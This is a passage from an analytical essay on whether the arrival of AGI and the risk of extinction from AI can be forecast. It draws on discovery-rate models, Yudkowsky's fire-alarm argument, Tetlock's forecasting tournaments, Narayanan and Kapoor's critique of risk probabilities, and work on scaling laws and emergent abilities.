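If the field has produced 12 major discoveries in 60 years, $\lambda$ is about 0.2 per year. The chance of another is then 63% within five years and 86% within ten. A forecaster can estimate these probabilities without knowing what the discovery will be, and can check whether such estimates are well calibrated by making them for many fields and comparing them with what happens.

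AGI may need several more discoveries. If it needs $k$ of them, the chance that they have all arrived after $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}.$$

With the same rate of 0.2 per year, this gives:

| Discoveries still needed | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% |

Someone who thinks the three rows are equally likely should give a probability of 40% for ten years and 65% for twenty. These forecasts are logically possible, though they may be poor. They depend heavily on the guess about how many discoveries are missing, which a theory of intelligence would help improve.

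Deutsch could make a better objection, that the rate itself may change. New knowledge affects how quickly people make further discoveries, and AI that does research could change the rate a great deal. He accepts probabilities that come from a good explanation, such as the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but he rejects them for objects from beyond the solar system because nobody has a way to estimate them. Counting past discoveries doesn't explain why the rate should hold. This is a reason to doubt the table, especially the twenty-year column. (Where there are too few past discoveries to count, as with the next new paradigm in AI, some forecasters use the Lindy rule instead.) But people can investigate whether discovery rates are steady, and the answer may differ between fields.

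Deutsch is also less strict in practice. In the same interview, he praises a book for the explanatory reasons behind its prediction that the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984. He says the date was off by only five years, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. By his own standard, a society's future depends on political knowledge that nobody has yet, so it is hard to see why he should allow a date for the Soviet collapse and forbid one for AGI.

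The nuclear example shows a limit of forecasting, since nobody in 1900 could have given nuclear power a probability when nobody had thought of it. AGI is more like television or powered flight, which people could describe before they could build them. Some of the ideas needed for AGI may be as unimaginable now as nuclear power was in 1900, but a forecaster using the table only has to estimate how many there are.

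People can sometimes use an explanation to predict part of a future discovery. Deutsch admires a passage in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land, and that the far south has many more icebergs than the far north, so there must be a continent there.

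The effects of a discovery are harder to forecast than its date in one respect. An economist can estimate what would happen to wages if companies could buy software that did any office job for a tenth of the present cost, which is the sort of conditional prediction Popper allowed. To say what *will* happen to wages, the economist must also predict how governments, companies and workers will respond, and what else people will invent in the meantime. Deutsch's forecaster failed at this step even after learning about nuclear power in advance.

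### What Wright and Fermi said

It is logically possible, then, to assign probabilities to the dates of discoveries, but people may still be bad at judging them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in a 2017 essay that people are bad at this, and that the world should not wait for a clear sign that AGI is near. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% did so when two actors beside them ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look foolish, and that an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no such alarm for AGI, only signs that, like the smoke, people will always be able to explain away.

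He supports this with cases in which even the inventors didn't know how close they were. In 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

The Wright story is genuine, but accounts differ on how far off Wilbur thought flight was. Aviation Quotations traces the fifty-year figure to a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, in which Wilbur accepted a gold medal, joked about his "inability as a prophet" and recalled a private remark from seven years earlier. In another account he wrote that he had expected people to fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. The biographer Fred C. Kelly, whom O'Malley quotes in *It was encouraging to learn...*, gives the figure as a thousand years.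 In all three versions, Wilbur was discouraged after the 1901 glider trials. Over the following months the brothers tested model wings in a wind tunnel and corrected the lift figures they had been using. What they learned soon made his forecast out of date, which fits Popper's argument that we cannot predict future knowledge.

Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction unlikely but possible, according to the physicist Leo Szilard. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that in early 1939, soon after news of nuclear fission reached America, he sent word to Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%, the same number Yudkowsky gives. Fermi had already thought of the idea himself and had spoken about it at a meeting in Washington.

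Nor was he giving a date. His doubt was about a physical fact, whether uranium releases enough neutrons when it splits to keep the reaction going. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons, using a rented gram of radium, and found them in an afternoon. Fermi confirmed the result with an experiment of his own. Within months, he and Szilard believed that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out that it wouldn't. By then they were making the opposite mistake. (Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the source.)

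Szilard is a better example for Yudkowsky than Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book, dates Szilard's idea of a chain reaction to September 1933. Szilard believed in the idea as much as anyone and looked for a suitable element for years, but he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw his patent. Chemists in Berlin had just split uranium, which was the discovery he needed, but he didn't hear about it until January.

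Yudkowsky also cites the example of Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that Rutherford said he meant with the means and knowledge of the time, a qualification people usually leave out. His remark was therefore a fair description of what was possible in 1933, not a forecast. It still fits Yudkowsky's complaint that scientists judge how far off something is by how hard it would be with today's tools.

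These cases show that leading experts can be close to a breakthrough without knowing it, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for being surprising. If "fifty years" means an average wait of fifty years in the steady-rate model, the chance that the invention arrives within two years is $1 - e^{-2/50}$, or about 4%. If experts made a hundred such forecasts, all perfectly calibrated, about four of the inventions would arrive within two years, and an essay covering only those four would make the forecasts look worse than they were. Experts also predict breakthroughs too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades.

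Yudkowsky argues that an expert who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. A few good cases are enough to make this plausible, because he doesn't claim that a solution predicted to be fifty years away is always two years away. The steady-rate model has the same feature. If discoveries arrive every five years on average, a sensible forecaster always expects to wait another five years, even on the day before the next discovery.

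### A two-year test for confident experts

At a conference where well-known AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and a few months later a new method reached about 70%. The Winograd prediction seems to have held, but only just, since language models reached about 90% in 2019.

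Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real model of progress behind their long timelines. If they could tell what would be impossible after ten more years of research, he argued, they should have been able to name plenty of things that would still be impossible after two. This doesn't quite follow. Most people don't know the lightest weight they would fail to lift, but they know they can't lift a car. Similarly, a researcher might be unable to say where AI will be in two years and still have good reason to think AGI is much further away.

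The question is still a good one, because anyone can soon check the answers. Benson-Tilsen's list of things that language models probably wouldn't do answered much the same question. The question can also be reversed, so that people who expect AGI within a few years name the most impressive feat they are sure AI will achieve in the next two.

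## Why long-range and unprecedented events are hard to forecast

Finding out how often experts are right takes a systematic count of their hits and misses, not just stories like those about Wright and Fermi. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made such a count for politics and economics, collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts over nearly twenty years, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

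### Experts against chance

Tetlock usually gave experts three possible outcomes and asked for the probability of each. Collins gives an example in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, where an economy could grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that assigns each outcome a probability of one third.

The average expert had a doctorate and 12 years' experience but barely beat random guessing. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts. A simple rule that predicted more of the same did better than the experts, and statistical models did better still. Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

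Tetlock says his study did not show that experts might as well guess at random, though people often cite it as proof of that. The design also favoured random guessing. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's point that every option on the list was plausible, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million per cent next year.

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones mainly in how they thought. Tetlock used the name "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea to everything and "foxes" for people who draw on many small ideas. Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more. After a surprise, foxes moved their probabilities 59% of the distance that probability theory required, while hedgehogs moved theirs 19% of it.

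Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios, which matters for AI because many AI forecasts start from such scenarios. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the question into many scenarios, with different election results, referendums and recessions. Each scenario seemed plausible once it was spelled out, and the probabilities now added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

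### What the tournaments tested

Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity and given them little reason to try hard. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams competed to forecast events such as changes in the oil price and clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In the first two years, its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

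Better statistical methods for combining forecasts contributed most to this lead. Recruiting good forecasters, training them and having them work together each added roughly 10%. Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters, the first superforecasters, into teams of their own. They did just as well the following year, though some experts had predicted that their luck would run out. Their continued success is good evidence that forecasting is a skill.

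However, the tournament tested this skill only on certain questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most questions covered events between a month and a year ahead, and that the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Forecasters therefore did not have to predict events ten years ahead or tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one to qualify as superforecasters.

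### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Few people have scored forecasts made decades ahead, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one that is clear enough, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

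Tetlock also asked two small groups of experts long-range questions, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked both groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and he also asked the 1997 group which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers once the 25 years were up, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They had picked subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

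A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. The score is the chance that, given one random event of each kind, the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Forecasters and subject | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
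|---|---|---|
| Specialists on nuclear weapons | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Other forecasters on nuclear weapons | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Specialists and others on borders | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but how quickly depended on the subject. On average, specialists put the chance of India, Pakistan and North Korea each becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years at between 71% and 75%, and all three did. They gave Taiwan 1% and Japan 5%. Their largest errors were for Iran, at 52%, and Iraq, at 37%, neither of which became a declared nuclear power. Specialists did no better than anyone else at forecasting borders.

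The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs money, technology and a leader who thinks the weapon is worth building, and specialists can check each country for these. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to make a similar list. If Treisman is right, how far ahead a forecast looks matters less than whether the forecaster knows what to look for.

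The pseudonymous writer niplav found a similar pattern on prediction websites, where forecasts of the same event generally get better as the event approaches. Across different questions, however, there was almost no link between accuracy and how far away the event was. People may ask long-range questions mostly about things that seem predictable, so a good average score on those questions doesn't mean that forecasting further ahead is no harder.

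The 25-year study is encouraging but small. Only four of its forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought the chance was 2% had to say 0. Of all answers, 65% were 0. The study therefore did not measure how well people judge very small risks.

It does show how much a single catastrophe can affect forecasters' scores. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Nobody knows how close nuclear war came. Even if the true risk had been 5% *every year*, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years would have been $0.95^{25}$,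 or about 28%.

### Small differences and forecasts that change the outcome

In some systems, small errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the forecaster can tolerate an error 32 times the original, the forecast stays useful for ten days, or five doublings. Measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would add less than a week. Some sceptics think history works like this too, and that long-range political forecasts are therefore impossible.

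Small disturbances make some long-range outcomes unpredictable, but not all. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will predictably be warmer than January because the sun's height affects temperature far more than small disturbances do. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about politics, where some forces counteract disturbances. AI probably has both more and less predictable quantities. Total spending on computer chips depends on decisions by many companies, so one odd decision makes little difference. The date of a particular breakthrough, however, may depend on one researcher changing jobs.

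Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of human affairs can also change the outcome, because people react to them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry planned around this trend, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law's long success is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that technology follows smooth curves by itself. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could similarly help bring AGI about if it persuades investors to pay for the computers.

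Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody worries about it, and every ten points of announced risk lead people to take precautions that remove four points. A forecaster who announces 40% brings the real chance down to 24%, and so turns out to be wrong. The number that stays true after people have heard it is the solution of

$$p = 0.4 - 0.4p,$$

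which is about 29%. A forecaster can thus allow for the reaction, but only by knowing how strongly people will react. If AI never causes a catastrophe, some people will say the warnings were foolish and others that they worked, and the outcome alone won't settle who is right.

### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a sound basis for a number like "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction". They think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify to a reasonable doubter, though they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to one-off events. They know of only three ways to justify such a probability: past cases, a theory and the forecaster's record.

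Past cases work well for forecasting in car insurance. An insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by 20%. The choice of comparison group matters more in politics. In 2015, people forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. The data don't determine which of these classes to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

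To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that AI extinction differs from ordinary cases only in degree, which weakens the claim that it has no reference class. But a reference class is only useful if people who disagree about the forecast can agree to use it, and people who disagree about AI extinction haven't agreed on one.

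A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, yet scientists can estimate the risk. They use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how quickly impacts become rarer as the energy increases, then extend that relationship to larger ones. They also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy it would take to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Both steps rely on physics that is the same for large rocks as for small ones.

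People have tried to calculate how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumptions behind this calculation are much shakier than those about asteroids, and point out that the result wouldn't show whether anyone could control such a system. A commenter on their essay adds that scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products do what people want. Two forecasters who give different probabilities may simply be assuming different amounts of safety work.

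### The spread in the 2022 tournament

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. The most thorough collection of such judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute counts 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others. These are the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive:

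| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Estimates varied even more within each group than between the group medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much.

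Most of the disagreement between the two groups is about what AGI would do rather than when it would arrive. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

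Part of the spread may come from how people handle small numbers. When the organisers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. Someone whose answer can change that much with the wording doesn't really have a probability in mind. The forecasters had thought much harder about the question than the public had, but this result is still the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's description of such estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

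The disagreement shows only that many careful people must be badly wrong, not that the risk is small. If the true figure is 3%, most superforecasters' estimates were far too low, and if it is 0.001%, most AI experts' estimates were far too high.

### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates small risks

If some forecasters have proved more reliable than others, people could trust them without following their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor think this doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, partly because you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks.

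Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million risk a probability of one in a hundred. They say it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F's average score is better than G's. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's fault.

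The numbers are so large because F and G rarely disagree. If the true probability is $p$ and G says 0.01, G's Brier score is worse by $(0.01-p)^2$ on average. This only happens when $p$ is below 0.01, so the average gap over all questions is

$$\int_0^{0.01} (0.01-p)^2\,dp = \frac{0.01^3}{3} \approx 0.00000033.$$

Luck matters far more than that. Even F, who is perfect, gets a bad score whenever something unlikely happens, and the variance of a single Brier score is about 0.039. If the two forecasters answer different questions, one of them may simply get luckier ones. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the expected gap has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages. The number of questions each must answer is then

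$$N = \frac{1.645^2 \times 2 \times 0.039}{(0.01^3/3)^2} \approx 1.9 \text{ trillion}.$$

This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a trillion. For the logarithmic score, the same calculation gives about 2 billion. Their figure for this score is lower because they only calculated the order of magnitude.

But the example assumes that F and G forecast *different* events, and a sensible organiser wouldn't compare them that way. The teams in IARPA's tournament answered an identical set of questions, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* notes. If F and G do so too, they give the same answer 99% of the time and get exactly the same score for it, so the luck on those questions cancels out. The variance of the difference between their scores falls from about 0.078 to about $0.01^4/3$, or 0.0000000033. The expected gap is the same as before, which gives

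$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{0.01^4/3}{(0.01^3/3)^2} = 1.645^2 \times \frac{3}{0.01^2} \approx 81{,}000.$$

Most of these questions are still a waste of time, because F and G agree on them. If the organiser asks only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 810 questions are enough.

| What F and G forecast | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Different events of any probability | 1.9 trillion | 2.1 billion |
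| The same events of any probability | 81,000 | 108,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | 810 | 1,080 |

The figures in the bottom row are rough because only about four of the 810 events would happen, and a formula based on averages is less exact with so few. An organiser also can't know the true probabilities, but could pick events that nearly everyone considers very unlikely. A simpler test can detect an extreme exaggerator. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, G's numbers are probably too high, because the chance of that would be only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, if they were right.

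So the fault is detectable, and an organiser could reach 800 questions by asking about coups, bank failures and earthquakes in many countries. Finding enough questions gets harder as the risks shrink, though. Showing in the same way that someone's one-in-10,000 estimates are too high would take about 30,000 unrelated events. Hardly any of today's track records would help, because IARPA's organisers deliberately left out very unlikely events.

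Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of the plausible range. The best choice is the average, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should say 0.505%. That is about fifty times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the correct probability for someone who doesn't know which figure is right.

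The tournament couldn't use either rule for extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the prize. It instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates, because superforecasters were no better than AI experts at predicting the experts' answers. They were better only at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

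### The case for giving a number anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible". They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman wants to know by how much. When people use words instead of numbers, they can miss that they disagree, because one person means 10% by "very unlikely" and another means one in a million.

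She also thinks that numerical forecasts are useful because the size of a change in someone's forecast after an event shows what that person had expected. One person might put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. If an AI-assisted cyberattack then shut down the US power grid for a day, the first person, who had given this a 1% chance, might raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, might go only from 10% to 10.2%.

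The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of learning that the risk is one in a thousand makes the initial risk at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's starting estimate of one in a million. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "still unlikely, but more worrying" after it.

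Her real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, the combined forecast on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. It rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still explaining why Russia wouldn't attack. The invasion began on 24 February. The forecasters had no obvious base rate, but they combined scattered news into a useful forecast.

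A single success doesn't prove much, and the case differs from AI extinction in an important way. Everyone agreed that troops gathering at a border made an invasion more likely. People who disagree about AI don't agree on what would count as a comparable sign, which is probably why so few of them changed their minds during the tournament. Hickman answers that this is a reason to look for such signs and write down in advance how one would react to them. That is a good defence of making forecasts. It doesn't tell a government whether to believe 3% or 0.38%, and that was Narayanan and Kapoor's question. (What governments should do when they can't tell is a separate matter.)

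### Whether skill carries over

Much of the dispute now depends on whether people who are good at forecasting ordinary events are also good at forecasting unprecedented ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no evidence that they are. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would prepare. Hickman thinks a record of forecasting AI should count for more, because someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably understands it poorly.

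The tournament allows a first test of her idea. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions, including some about AI, had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. As in Tetlock's first study, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

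This means that the available scores can't be used to identify the better extinction forecasts, if there are any, though it doesn't prove that skill never carries over. The questions covered renewable energy and bioweapons as well as AI, so a good total score might come from knowing about hydrogen prices rather than AI.

The 25-year study is more encouraging on a narrower question, whether forecasting skill lasts over longer horizons. The nuclear specialists did better than the others at both five and 25 years. The border specialists had no advantage, so expertise did not always bring skill. A forecaster who is good at predicting next year's AI systems might therefore also be good at predicting those of 2035. But whether such systems will kill everyone is a different subject, on which no forecaster has ever had feedback, so the same skill may not carry over.

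The chance of extinction from AGI by 2100 is the chance that AGI arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. Suppose two people both give AGI a 70% chance of arriving, but one thinks it would then have a 1% chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates are 0.7% and 7%. A long record of forecasting AI progress could show that both people deserve to be taken seriously about the 70%, but it would not help anyone choose between the 1% and the 10%.

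## Extending measured trends without a theory

People who forecast next year's AI scores rarely start from a theory of intelligence. They fit a curve to a measure that has risen steadily and extend the curve. Researchers have tested this method, called trend extrapolation, on dozens of older technologies, and it was more accurate than one would expect if forecasting required a theory.

### Sixty-two technologies and their costs

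Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the yearly cost and output of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means picking a past year, fitting a rule only to earlier data and checking its forecasts against what happened next. The general form of Moore's law makes cost fall by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes it fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles:

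$$\text{Moore: } c = c_0\,e^{-mt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = c_1\,x^{-w}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one unit, $t$ is time, $x$ is the number of units made so far, and the other letters are constants that differ between technologies.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially as well. If total production doubles every three years and cost falls 10% a year, cost falls 27% with each doubling, so both rules fit the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two rules' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction.

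If production growth slows, Wright's law predicts slower improvement, while Moore's law predicts improvement at the same pace. Anyone who extends an AI trend by date alone assumes, as Moore's law does, that progress depends only on time, even though spending on AI has grown enormously over the same years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They began with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. In their model, a lucky or unlucky year shifts every later year too. If a forecaster has seen $m$ yearly changes, the mean squared error of the forecast (in the logarithm of cost) after $\tau$ years grows roughly in proportion to

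$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The first term is accumulated luck, and the second comes from misjudging the slope. Real errors grew at about this rate, though they were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. Applied to solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, the full formula gives these forecasts:

| Years ahead | Median price per watt | Range with a two-thirds chance | Chance of a higher price than in 2013 |
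|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.64 to $0.86 | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | 5% |

After 17 years, the top of the forecast range is eight times the bottom, so the forecast is a poor guide to the exact price. It predicts the direction much better, because the steady fall gradually outweighs the random ups and downs.

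The results make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the period could not have known which trends would last. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improved faster did so less regularly. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half per year, but its yearly fluctuations were about forty times as large as those of milk.

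### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws resemble Wright's law, with the size of the model and the amount of training text in place of production. A widely used version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models and published this formula in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's average logarithmic score (the score used earlier for human forecasters) when it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in unfamiliar text. $N$ is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited $N$ and $D$, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

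The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted error under the formula is about $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936$. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take about a hundred times the computation and lower the predicted error to 1.81. This means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14% to 16%.

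OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used a similar extrapolation to accurately predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. The constants are less precise than they look, though. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a graph and got constants that put the larger model's error at 1.89 instead of 1.81.

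The formula predicts a model's error on text, but buyers care about what the model can do, and the formula doesn't show what a rise from 14% to 16% will let it do. OpenAI did use smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But on a test of whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew at the time, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The formula also leaves out training on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, which accounts for much of the recent progress.

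### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing but large ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. If such jumps are real, a forecaster watching the smaller models would get no warning.

In the 2023 research mentioned earlier, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to the marking scheme. Suppose a model adds long numbers, and the answer has ten digits. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

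| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

The first column rises gently, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-recognition networks by choosing a similarly strict measure.

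This makes sudden abilities much less mysterious, but users often care about the all-or-nothing measure. A program with one wrong line may not run at all. To predict whole programs, a forecaster has to find a smoother measure, extend it and convert the result back, and each step can go wrong. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this is hard even for multiple-choice tests, because a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options, which are harder to predict.

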